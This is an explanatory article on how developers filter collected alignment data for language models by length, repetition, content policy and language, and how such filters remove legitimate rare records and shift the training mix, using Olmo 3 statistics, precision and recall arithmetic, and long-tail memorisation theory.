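# Filtering collected alignment data by length, policy violation and manual review, and the loss of legitimate outliers

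## How alignment data are collected, and where filters are applied

A large language model is first trained to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. After this stage, called pretraining, it can continue a document but is unreliable at answering questions. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of alignment data, which shows how they want it to behave. These data include example answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. Some come from people paid to write or compare answers, some from ordinary users' chats, and a growing share from other language models.

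Collected data include answers that break off mid-sentence, answers that repeat one phrase until they reach the length limit, and user messages that developers don't want a model to learn from. Before training, developers therefore usually delete records that are too long, that break a content policy or that a human reviewer rejected. These filters remove real defects, but they also remove legitimate outliers, which are unusual records that are correct and wanted, and losing them changes what the model learns.

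### Instruction data and preference pairs

A record is one item of training data. In instruction data, each record is a prompt with a response for the model to imitate. The prompt might ask how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the response might be "Three to four days, in a closed container, if you cooled it quickly." A preference pair has one prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as preferred. If the second response to the rice question were "two weeks", the label would mark the first as preferred.

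*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, explains the three kinds of training that use these records. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the responses in instruction data, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers mask the prompt so that only the response counts towards the training error, and the model learns to answer users rather than write like them.

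Preference pairs can be used to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single score for a response. For each pair, training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This error depends only on the gap between the two scores, and it shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. In reinforcement learning, the main model then writes new responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The collected pairs therefore affect the main model only through the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the main model on the pairs directly. It uses the same form of error but replaces r with β·log(π/π_ref), where π is the response's probability under the model being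 trained, π_ref is its probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant.

Lambert points out that a preferred response only has to be better than the alternative shown, and that a model can learn from a well-labelled pair even when both responses are wrong. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a deliberate use of this. Further SFT on a stronger model's responses made the team's model worse, but the same responses improved it when the team paired each with a worse one and trained on the contrast. A quality filter that removed every record containing a bad response would have removed all of these pairs.

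### What counts as a post-hoc filter

A post-hoc filter is a rule that a developer applies after collection to keep or remove whole records. Several related practices also change which records a model sees, and they fail in different ways.

Instructions to annotators shape the data before any record exists. Lambert describes the long documents, full of corner cases and priorities, that a data buyer and a data vendor agree on before work starts. If those instructions discourage long answers, annotators never write them and nobody can count what is missing, whereas a filter applied after collection leaves deleted records that someone can inspect.

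Deduplication keeps one copy of each repeated record, so a type of record loses weight in training but seldom disappears. Selecting a small "best" subset removes much more. The developer ranks all the records, keeps, say, the top five thousand, and discards the rest, however good they are. A filter in the narrower sense removes only records that have a defect, though a quality threshold set high enough has the same effect as subset selection.

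Decontamination removes training records that overlap with the questions later used to test the model, so that the test score is not inflated. The records it removes may be excellent, and it can also remove records by mistake. Ettinger and colleagues compared runs of eight tokens and removed a record when at least half of the runs in a test question also appeared in it. They then had to write exceptions because stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols produced false matches.

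### The Olmo 3 filter list

Few developers publish their filters in usable detail. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, releases the data, code and filter scripts for its Olmo models. Ettinger and colleagues list six filters, written mainly for Olmo 3 Think, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Responses in the Olmo 3 Think dataset therefore include reasoning traces, most of which other models wrote.

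The first filters on the list concern licences and provenance. The team dropped sources with non-commercial or unclear licences. It also dropped the prompts that one dataset had taken from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had shared online, because their origin was questionable. These defects are legal and unrelated to the text, so any discarded record might be a good one.

A format check then removes empty responses and truncated ones. The script looks for a reasoning section that opens and never closes. A model that learns from half-finished answers may produce half-finished answers, so the defect is plain enough. The risk lies with hard problems, whose solutions run longest and are the likeliest to hit a length limit. For OpenThoughts3, a large set of mathematics, code and science problems, the team first regenerated the incomplete traces with a limit of 32,000 tokens in place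 of 16,000, and discarded only what still did not finish. (In one of its reinforcement learning runs, the same team did better by keeping cut-off responses in training.)

The third step depends on the domain. For code, the team ran each program against test cases. For prompts with an explicit constraint, such as a required word count, a script checked whether the response obeyed it. These checks target wrong answers, but GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote many of the test cases, and a correct program can fail a faulty test. Ordinary chats have no such tests, so the team relied on tags that came with the data and removed prompts or responses tagged as unsafe. A nurse's question about the dose at which a painkiller becomes dangerous could easily be tagged as unsafe.

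The next filter catches examples that mention other model developers or the date a model's knowledge ends. A model trained on other models' output tends to pick up their identity and may introduce itself under the wrong name. The filter can also catch an accurate answer about the history of chatbots, or working code that calls another company's model.

The repetition filter looks for sentences or paragraphs that occur ten times or more, and for phrases that occur fifty times or more. It is meant to catch responses that are long because the model repeated itself or failed to stop. Ettinger and colleagues found mass repetition in 0.1% of the responses from QwQ, one of the models that supplied their traces, and note that such traces can still end in a correct answer. A correct answer is not enough reason to keep the trace, since a model trained on it would imitate the repetition too. Repetition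 is legitimate in some responses, such as a song with a long refrain or a table in which most cells hold the same value.

Finally, the team removed any response in which 5% or more of the characters were Chinese, to keep the model responding in English. This rule would also remove translation exercises and explanations that quote a classical Chinese poem. Because it identifies Chinese characters by Unicode range, and Japanese uses many of the same characters, it would probably remove a lot of correct Japanese too.

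Alongside these six filters, the team sorted its chat prompts by topic and removed or thinned out those it judged irrelevant to a text model, such as requests for images and excess bare greetings. The team reports that behaviour improved "qualitatively" on a small internal test set it had written by hand. However, this filter can discard requests for photos paired with the honest reply that the model cannot make one, and a moderate number of these records are worth keeping.

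Each phase usually removed between 0 and 1% of the data, though the published counts for some individual datasets fall outside that range.

| Prompt source | Records before | Records after | Total loss | Largest loss at one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, newly added prompts | 74,997 | 36,417 | 51.4% | domain checks, 48.09% |
| WildChat, prompts reused from an earlier project | 57,407 | 45,917 | 20.0% | domain checks, 14.57% |
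| OpenAssistant | 7,094 | 6,800 | 4.1% | Chinese characters, 3.86% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1,200,000 | 1,160,972 | 3.3% | format, 3.22% |
| WildJailbreak | 41,420 | 41,100 | 0.8% | content, 0.61% |
| SYNTHETIC-2 | 104,913 | 104,569 | 0.3% | Chinese characters, 0.32% |

WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, is the main exception. The domain step, which removes chats tagged unsafe, took out almost half of its newly added prompts. Ettinger and colleagues do not break that figure down, so readers cannot tell how many of the roughly 35,500 missing records were harmful, merely coarse, or fine. The tags also describe the original conversation with ChatGPT, but the team had a different model, DeepSeek R1, write new responses for its chat prompts, so a record may have been removed because of text it no longer contained.

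In the smaller OpenAssistant row, the Chinese-character rule removed about 270 records. Volunteers wrote that collection in many languages, so some of those records may well have been Chinese answers to Chinese questions. Whether removing them was an error depends on the model's purpose as well as on the records themselves. The loss is defensible for a model meant to work in English, but for a multilingual model the same rule and threshold would delete data the developer wanted.

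### Rules, models and people in layers

Most pipelines combine several kinds of check. Rule-based filters are cheap but crude, model-based filters can take meaning into account but make their own mistakes, and manual review costs the most per record.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026), the report on an open model from a Chinese company, describes filtering SFT data in three steps. Rules first remove endless repetition, harmful content and personally identifiable information. Specialised models then check for unnatural mixing of languages. The last step is decontamination, with digits masked so that a test problem still matches after someone has changed its numbers. The resulting dataset had 871,000 records, or 7.23 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 team also wanted to stop its model drifting between languages, but it used a character count, which cannot distinguish a drifting answer from a translation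 lesson. A model asked whether the mixing is unnatural might be able to.

Filters on ranked responses can remove more legitimate data than they appear to. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and WeChat, describes how prompts were filtered for reinforcement learning. Each prompt came with at least seven ranked responses. For most sources, the prompt and the top-ranked response each had to exceed 50 characters, which excludes prompts whose best response is a correct one-word answer. A second check discarded the prompt if its top-ranked response was garbled, repetitive, a plain refusal, or only a greeting or a request for clarification. About 36,000 prompts remained. A refusal that ranks above at least six alternatives may well be the right reply, but the second check discards its prompt. It also discards ambiguous questions for which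 the best reply is to ask what the user meant.

People review the data at several points. During decontamination, the Olmo team manually inspected matching phrases to decide which were harmless. Human judgement matters more with paid preference data. Lambert sketches a contract worth about $500,000 in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks. He expects the buyer to reject a larger share of the early batches for poor quality, because both sides are still calibrating. Some of the rejected work is careless, but some may come from annotators who read an unclear instruction in a sensible way that the buyer had not foreseen.

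### Missed defects and false removals

A filter can err in two directions. It can keep a defective record, which is a missed defect, or delete a correct and wanted one, which is a false removal. Two standard ratios describe how often it does each:

- Precision is the number of defective records removed, divided by all records removed. Low precision means many false removals.
- Recall is the number of defective records removed, divided by all defective records in the data. Low recall means many missed defects.

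Adding another filter to a stack cannot lower the recall of bad records or reduce the number of good records wrongly removed, because records removed by earlier filters stay removed. False removals may increase, since each good record has one more test to pass.

Developers most often publish the share of data removed, but that figure doesn't determine a filter's precision or recall. The Olmo team found mass repetition in 0.1% of QwQ's output. At that rate, a set of 100,000 responses would contain about 100 runaway responses. Suppose a filter catches all of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other 99,900. It removes about 200 responses in all, or 0.2% of the data, which is within the 0 to 1% range. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is only 50%, because half of the responses it removed were good. When defects are rare, even a tiny rate of wrong flags can produce as many false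 removals as true ones, so a small total loss is not evidence that the filter is accurate.

Precision also takes less work to estimate than recall. A reviewer can estimate precision by reading a sample of the deleted records, and in this example a hundred would give a fair idea. Estimating recall requires searching the records that the filter kept, where defects are rare. If the filter had missed half of the runaway responses, a reviewer would have to read about 2,000 of the kept records to find one.

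## What makes an unusual record legitimate

Nobody can work out a filter's precision or recall without first deciding which records are good, and that decision is hardest for records that look odd. A legitimate outlier is a record that meets three conditions:

- It is unusual: few other records in the collection have a similar length, topic or judgement.
- It is correct: the response does what the prompt asks, accurately and in full. In a preference pair, the label reflects a careful judgement under the raters' instructions.
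- It is wanted: the developer would be happy for the finished model to learn from it.

The same record can pass in one project and fail in another. A long contract is unusual among everyday chats but ordinary in a collection of legal documents, and a developer building a children's tutor may not want it.

Records can be unusual for three reasons. Some are defective, meaning they contain a fault the model would copy, such as a false statement or an endless loop. Some have no fault but lie outside the intended use, like correct Chinese answers in the data for the English-language Olmo 3. The rest are rare cases that the developer wants, and only these are legitimate outliers. Deleting them is a mistake, unlike deleting records outside the intended use, which is a decision about the product.

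### The limits of surface measurements

A surface measurement is a number that a script can compute without judging whether the text is right. Examples are the word count, the number of repeated phrases and perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A filter that uses only one such number treats all records with the same value alike. If a requested contract and a runaway response both have 6,000 words, any length limit keeps both or deletes both.

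Switching to another measurement can introduce different errors. A repetition count catches runaway responses, but it can also flag people who repeat themselves. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for a model that flags machine-made faults in text. Those instructions need a tie-breaking rule to distinguish human hesitation, such as "I I I just couldn't remember what to buy", from a machine loop, such as a Cinderella story that keeps returning to the same sentence. Perplexity can fail to catch such loops. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports that looping text had surprisingly low perplexity, probably because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. A filter that deletes high-perplexity text could therefore keep the loop and delete a correct answer written in dialect.

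Examining a model's internal features doesn't settle whether an unusual record is legitimate either. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a study of these features in Qwen language models, found that the same features respond to endless repetition and to harmless repetition, such as when a user asks the model to repeat a question. The researchers had expected different features to activate. The two cases differ in whether the prompt called for the repetition, which can't be measured from the response alone.

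### Hard cases

Suppose a user asks for a complete contract for renovating a house, and the response runs to 6,000 words. This record is unusual, since *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024) cites an estimate that outputs above 2,000 words make up only 0.1% of chat data for SFT. It is a legitimate outlier if the clauses are sound and the developer wants a model that can draft contracts, but it would be defective if the user had asked for a single page. Removing long responses can limit how much a model writes. In an experiment for *LongWriter* (2024), researchers removed SFT responses above 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words, and the longest outputs of the resulting models were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively.

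An answer that loops for 6,000 words is defective even if its first paragraph is perfect. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) cites earlier work in which repetition by models correlated with repetition in their training data. The correlation doesn't prove causation, but the risk is clear enough to justify removing such answers.

A needlessly long preamble is a less obvious fault. A response that gives the right time for boiling an egg after 300 accurate words on the history of breakfast passes a test of correctness, but a model that imitates it will learn to ramble. The record is therefore unwanted as instruction data until someone trims it. The same response could still serve as the rejected alternative to a direct answer in a preference pair, so the definition has to apply to the whole record rather than the response alone.

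Suppose a woman quotes threats from her former partner and asks whether they would support a restraining order. She is mentioning violent language without using it to threaten anyone. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) explains how systems that miss this distinction can classify replies to hate speech as hateful. Emotional language can also cause false alarms. In *Moderating Harm* (2025), a test of language models on YouTube comments, GPT often flagged remarks about mental health that human reviewers considered harmless.

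Sometimes the written criterion is at fault. Under one criterion in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), content is unsafe if sensitive expressions are "explicit, repeated, severe, or dominant". A moderator who applied that rule faithfully would probably reject the woman's message. Her record is a legitimate outlier if the collected response is helpful, but it is defective if the response is a curt refusal, even though nothing is wrong with her question.

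The last case is a preference label that contradicts those of nine other raters. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from raters' beliefs and experience. A developer can't tell from a nine-to-one count which of these produced the label. The tenth rater may have clicked the wrong button, or may be the only one who noticed that the popular answer gives a dangerous dose. On a matter of taste, the label may be a sincere minority view, and the developer then has to decide whether the model should learn from it.

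### The mixture model and its hidden premise

Most data cleaning rests on a simple statistical picture. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, set it out explicitly. They assume that the collected records come from a mixture of two distributions:

P = (1 − a)·P_good + a·P_bad

Here a is the share of records from the bad distribution. Cleaning means removing or correcting those records until only records from P_good remain.

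This definition doesn't specify where the bad records lie. For a record whose measured value is m, such as its length, Bayes' rule gives

P(bad | m) = a·p_bad(m) / [(1 − a)·p_good(m) + a·p_bad(m)]

where p_bad(m) and p_good(m) describe how common the value m is among bad and good records. The denominator is the overall frequency of m. If a value is rare, the denominator is small, but that alone reveals nothing about the fraction. A developer who deletes extreme values needs the further premise that bad records dominate there, and few state it.

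*SEER* (2025), which presents a method for training reasoning models to write shorter reasoning, is an exception. It says that a small fraction of samples can be extremely long "due to overthinking or looping". Its default filter deletes every sample longer than the median plus one median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the samples from the median. About half of the samples lie further from the median than this, so the rule deletes roughly a quarter of all samples if lengths are spread evenly around the median, and more if the long tail is on the upper side. An earlier step has already discarded invalid outputs, such as code that fails its tests, so many of the deleted samples presumably contain good solutions. The designers want short reasoning and can treat long solutions as outside the intended use, but this justification would not apply to a developer who used the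 same rule on general chat data.

*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) relies on a similar premise for models that read images as well as text. It keeps a preference pair only if both responses have a perplexity below a threshold and the gap between their log-probabilities lies within a set range. The perplexity threshold tests fluency, but a correct response full of rare technical terms can fail it.

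The two-part mixture also leaves out variety among the good records. Yeh and Li count a pair as low-quality if both responses are poor, even when the label is right and the pair could still be useful. P_good is also a mixture of many kinds of record, from recipes to contracts, and a filter may affect each kind very differently.

### One per cent of the data, 80% of one kind

In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 records, 500 are long documents that users requested. A length cap removes 600 runaway responses and 400 of these documents, or 1% of the data. Its precision is 60%, so the usual premise that most removed records are bad holds. Yet the cap has deleted 80% of the requested documents.

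The damage would barely change the average test score. Suppose requests for long documents make up 0.5% of the test prompts and the model's success rate on them falls from 80% to 20%. The overall score then drops by 0.3 percentage points, which a developer could easily mistake for random variation.

Outside language modelling, *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) similarly reports that removing suspect records from app-store data never improved the model's overall score. All three detectors agreed on only 7,598 of 870,514 apps. According to the study, correcting under 1% of the data can't be expected to shift an average over 261,155 test apps, and the removed apps also carried useful information.

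### Feldman's long-tail argument

Whether the 100 surviving documents are enough depends on how models learn rare kinds of record. The best-known theory comes from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers a classifier, a model that assigns a label to each input. His argument has four premises:

1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations with a long tail of frequencies. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species in many settings. Most of these combinations are rare, but together they make up a substantial share of all pictures.
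2. The learner does not know the frequencies in advance.
3. For many subpopulations, the learner can't predict the right label until it has seen an example.
4. Learning one example correctly makes the learner more likely to label the rest of that subpopulation correctly. Feldman calls this coupling.

In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation accounts for about 1/n of all cases, learning its single example reduces the error by about 1/n. If it is far rarer, learning the example gains almost nothing. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner that ignores all one-off examples loses the valuable ones too. To get close to the lowest possible error, it must memorise them, which in Feldman's sense means labelling an example correctly only because it was in the training data.

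His main theorem puts a price on failing to do so. The learner's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of one-off examples that it gets wrong, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. In words, τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are then one-offs, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and a learner that doesn't fit them does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible. Filtering followed by training is itself a way of learning, so the theorem applies to a developer who deletes the one-offs beforehand.

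Under the theory, memorising an isolated example's label is worthwhile as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. But if a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. Removing a record that contradicts many similar ones is therefore safer than removing one that has no neighbours.

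Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) conclude in *SoK*, a review of research on memorisation, that a mislabelled example and a useful example of a rare subpopulation are statistically indistinguishable during training, because the model memorises both. The useful one also improves predictions on other examples, but a developer can see this only if the test set contains similar cases. Developers can still partly separate the two in practice. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) found that calibrating a classifier's probabilities, so that they match how often it is right, helped detectors tell minority-class examples from mislabelled ones.

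Experiments support the theory, though the effect in language is modest. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that image classifiers memorise some training examples that significantly improve accuracy on similar test images. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews it memorised most were often mixed, such as a negative one that opens by praising the film's "tremendous promise". Removing the 30% most memorised examples lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 points for removing 30% at random.

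### Limits for pretrained models

Feldman's third premise is the weakest when a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model. The model may have been trained on thousands of contracts before fine-tuning provides its first example of how to answer a request for one.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, build this into a theory of SFT. They define the prior barrier, B, as the logarithm of the pretrained model's support for the strongest rival concept divided by its support for the one the developer wants to teach. In their idealised model, beyond a minimum sample size, it is enough to have

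n ≥ (8/ε)·(B + log(1/(mδ)))

examples. Here ε is the average evidence that one example provides against the rival that is hardest to rule out, m reflects how much support the model already gives to concepts very close to the target, and δ is the tolerated error. If B is zero or negative, the barrier adds nothing to the requirement. If it is large, a single example achieves little. How rare a record is in the fine-tuning data is therefore a poor guide to its value, because its value also depends on what the model already knows.

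Their experiments give this idea only mild support. They selected 5,000 or 10,000 examples from a pool of about 300,000. Selecting more examples for concepts with high barriers scored 0.26 to 0.56 points higher than splitting the selection equally across five capabilities. But in one of the four settings, choosing examples at random scored as well as their method.

Evidence on rare solution methods is more encouraging. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, fine-tuned models on one, two, four or eight solutions per mathematics problem and used another model to label the methods in them, which identified 138 methods, many of them rare. Models trained on the larger sets used the rare methods more often on other reasoning tasks, and solved more questions with them. However, the larger sets also contained more solutions of every kind, so the rare methods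 may not explain all of the improvement. Hou and colleagues also counted a method as covered only if it appeared at least 100 times, far more than the single example Feldman considered.

The gap between the theory and alignment data is wider, because a classifier has one right label to learn for each example, whereas a request for a contract has many good answers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorising errors can degrade a model when the data are very noisy, and that it is unclear how far some of the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. The long-tail argument is a good reason to check what a filter deletes from each rare kind of record, but it doesn't determine how many contracts a developer should keep.

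### When unusual records do harm

Keeping unusual records also carries a risk, because a few bad ones can influence training far more than their number suggests. In the worked example, suppose that runaway responses and requested documents average 8,000 tokens and all other responses average 300. If the cap caught every runaway response, those 600 records made up 0.6% of the dataset but about 12% of its response tokens. When training weights every token equally, they have roughly 12% of the influence. *SEER* similarly warns that very long reasoning can dominate both the cost of training and what the model learns. Length also gives the requested documents extra influence, so deleting them removes a larger share of the training signal than of the records.

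*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on outliers can weaken a model's safety training even when those outliers look harmless.

A crude filter can therefore be worth using despite its false removals. The cap in the example deletes 600 runaway responses and 400 documents, so it does more good than harm as long as losing a document is, on average, less than 1.5 times as harmful as keeping a runaway response. The harm from each lost document probably rises as fewer remain, because losing the last 50 of the 500 may leave a model with no example of a long document to learn from, while losing the first 50 may make little difference.

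## How removal changes what the model learns from

When a length cap deletes 400 contracts, every kind of record it doesn't remove becomes a larger share of the data. The model therefore learns from a different mix, and anyone who knows what fraction of each kind of record remains can calculate it.

### The selection formula

Let p(x, y) be the share of the collected records that pair prompt x with response y, and let k(x, y) be the keep probability, the chance that such a record survives the filter. After filtering, its share is

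q(x, y) = p(x, y)·k(x, y) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p(x, y)·k(x, y) over all prompts and responses, which is the fraction of the collection that survives. Multiplying by k takes out the deleted records, and dividing by Z makes the remaining shares add up to 1. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) derives the same relation from Bayes' rule. The relation holds for a script, a classifier or a human reviewer because it doesn't depend on why a record survives. A fixed rule makes k either 0 or 1 for a single record, but k can be a fraction when a developer averages it over a kind of record, such as contracts.

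Suppose that contracts make up 10% of the collected data and survive with probability 0.4, while ordinary chats make up 90% and survive with probability 0.98. Then

Z = 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.922

and contracts make up 0.04 / 0.922, or about 4.3%, of the filtered data. The filter has deleted only 7.8% of all records, yet contracts have lost more than half of their share. Chats have gained, from 90% to 95.7%, even though the filter deleted some of them too.

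A kind of record makes up a larger share of the dataset after filtering if its keep probability is above the average, Z, and a smaller share if it is below. If every record has the same keep probability, k equals Z and q equals p. Deleting records at random therefore shrinks a dataset without changing its mix, apart from chance variation. This makes a model trained after random removal a fair baseline for judging a filter.

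Supervised fine-tuning fits the model to q. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, shows that fine-tuning on filtered responses minimises the cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch, between the model and a distribution proportional to μ·R. Here μ is how often a response originally occurred and R is its reward. If R is 1 for kept responses and 0 for deleted ones, this distribution is q. Because p does not appear in the training objective, the model cannot recover the original mix from the filtered data.

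### Rules that look at the prompt and rules that look at the response

A rule that looks only at the prompt gives every response to that prompt the same keep probability, so k(x, y) reduces to k(x). Among the surviving answers to x, the share of answer y is then

q(y | x) = p(x, y)·k(x) / Σ p(x, y′)·k(x) = p(x, y) / Σ p(x, y′) = p(y | x)

where the sums run over all responses y′ to x. Both k(x) and Z cancel. The filter changes how often a question appears, but the surviving copies come with the same mix of answers as before.

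If the rule looks at the response, k varies from answer to answer and does not cancel:

q(y | x) = p(y | x)·k(x, y) / k̄(x)

Here k̄(x) is the average probability of keeping an answer to question x. After filtering, the question's share of the data becomes p(x)·k̄(x) / Z, so a rule that filters responses usually changes the mix of questions as well as the answers.

A dataset might contain 100 records in which people ask how to treat a sprained ankle, 60 with a short answer and 40 with a detailed one.

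| | Records left | Short answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 100 | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) |
| After a prompt rule that deletes half of all medical questions | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) |
| After a response rule that deletes three-quarters of detailed answers | 70 | 60 (86%) | 10 (14%) |

The prompt rule deletes more records, but a model trained on the rest still learns from the original balance of answers. The response rule raises the odds of a short answer from 1.5:1 to 6:1, a factor of four, which is the ratio of the two keep probabilities. *How to be fair?* (2024), a study of bias in classifiers, proves that selection likewise multiplies the odds between two labels by the ratio of their keep probabilities.

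The factor applies again each time a developer samples new answers from the trained model and filters them the same way. If each model reproduced its training mix exactly, detailed answers would fall from 14% to 4% in the next round and to 1% in the one after. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that when a model trains repeatedly only on its own curated outputs, the average reward, as the curators judge it, rises to its maximum and the variance of the reward falls to zero.

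The guarantee for prompt rules does not cover every learner. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, distinguishes learners that depend, given enough data, only on p(y | x) from those that also depend on how common each x is. In one experiment, people under 30 were nine times more likely than older people to enter the training set. The resulting disadvantage shrank with more data for logistic regression, which models p(y | x) directly, but not for a soft-margin support vector machine, which trades errors in one region against errors in another.

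A fine-tuned language model also predicts the response directly from the prompt, so in theory it belongs in the better group. But it has limited data and uses one set of parameters for all prompts. If a prompt rule deletes most requests for contracts, the model may still learn to write contracts badly because it trains on so few examples, even if those examples have good answers.

When new responses replace the originals in a dataset, a filter based on the original responses can end up selecting only among prompts. In the Olmo 3 team's WildChat data, a tag triggered by ChatGPT's original reply contains no information about the new answer beyond what the prompt reveals. Filtering on such tags could therefore change which questions Olmo 3 was trained on, but not the mix of new answers to a question that remained.

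*Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets for unwanted patterns, shows that filtering preference data by length can shorten a model's answers. The researchers took 199,000 preference pairs from Reddit and removed those in which one response was twice as long as the other, leaving 110,000. After DPO on the smaller set, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 56.6 words per answer, compared with 108.8 without the filter. Its accuracy at predicting preferences on held-out pairs fell by only 0.11%. The researchers wanted shorter answers, but a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the change in length. The filtered set was also much smaller, which may account for some of that change.

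Even a filter that makes no mistakes about individual responses can distort the mix of questions in a dataset. Developers of mathematics models often sample several solutions per problem and keep only those with the correct final answer. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined one popular dataset made this way and found no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest problems in its source. The hardest problems were the largest difficulty group in the source, but their solutions made up only 10.5% of the new dataset. Every deleted solution had a wrong answer, so precision was perfect in that sense. The hard problems disappeared because k̄(x) is the chance that the sampling model solves problem x, which is low for hard problems. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) adds that wrong solutions to a problem can converge on one particular wrong answer, which suggests a systematic misunderstanding.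 Deleting all the wrong solutions removes the evidence of that misunderstanding.

### Preference pairs

Filters on preference data commonly delete a pair if either response fails. By default, the reward trainer in TRL, an open-source training library, drops a pair if either the chosen or the rejected text exceeds 1,024 tokens. If the two responses pass or fail independently, the probability of keeping the pair is the product of their individual probabilities of passing.

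Suppose a developer pairs the ankle answers at random and then applies the response rule from the table. The mix of pairs changes as follows:

| Responses in the pair | Share before | Keep probability | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two detailed | 16% | 1/16 | 2.0% |
| One detailed, one short | 48% | 1/4 | 24.5% |
| Two short | 36% | 1 | 73.5% |

Filtering makes pairs of two detailed answers nearly eight times rarer. These pairs most directly train a reward model to distinguish a good detailed answer from a bad one.

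The main model can still write detailed answers during reinforcement learning, and the reward model has to score them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as forced extrapolation, in which the main model produces styles and lengths that were rare in the comparisons, so the data barely constrain their scores. If a reward model has learned from short answers that a little more detail is better, it may keep rewarding added detail beyond the point where people prefer it. Reinforcement learning would then push the main model to write more detail than people want.

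LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured how much accuracy a small reward model loses on unfamiliar data. They tested it on pairs of English summaries, then translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% on the English originals, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both. Unfamiliar responses also made the model overconfident. Translation is only a proxy for filtering, and it may have blurred real differences between summaries. Still, the result suggests that gaps in the training responses harm a reward model more than gaps in the training prompts.

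DPO also has this problem, even though it omits the separate reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit reward models with the scores implied by DPO-trained models. The two were about equally accurate on familiar data, but the DPO scores were less accurate on unfamiliar data, by 3% on average and 7% at worst.

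A quality filter that deletes pairs because one response is bad can leave a reward model with too few failures to learn from. *Position* (2026), a robotics paper, describes how three leading reward models scored videos of robots failing at their tasks, including one that spilled nuts outside a plate. All three assigned steadily rising rewards, even while the nuts were spilling. The paper attributes this to training data with too few examples of bad behaviour. Reward models for text may fail less dramatically, but they also learn what to penalise from rejected responses.

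Few developers check whether the pairs they delete were bad. *P²-DPO*, the work on models that read images and text, reports such a check. Its perplexity limit and its range for the gap between log-probabilities together removed 287 of 5,733 pairs. The researchers had chosen the range to keep the central 95% of pairs, so it would have deleted about 5% even from a flawless dataset. They then had a language model compare every pair with good and bad answers written by people. The model classified 510 pairs as invalid, and the filter had removed 236 of them. By that standard the filter had a precision of 82% but a recall of 46%, because more than half of the invalid pairs were not outliers on either measurement.

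### The DALL·E 2 filter

In 2022 OpenAI described how it had removed graphic violence and sexual content from the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train DALL·E 2, its image generator. The image technology is now mainly of historical interest, but this remains one of the fullest public accounts of how filtering pretraining data changed a model's behaviour.

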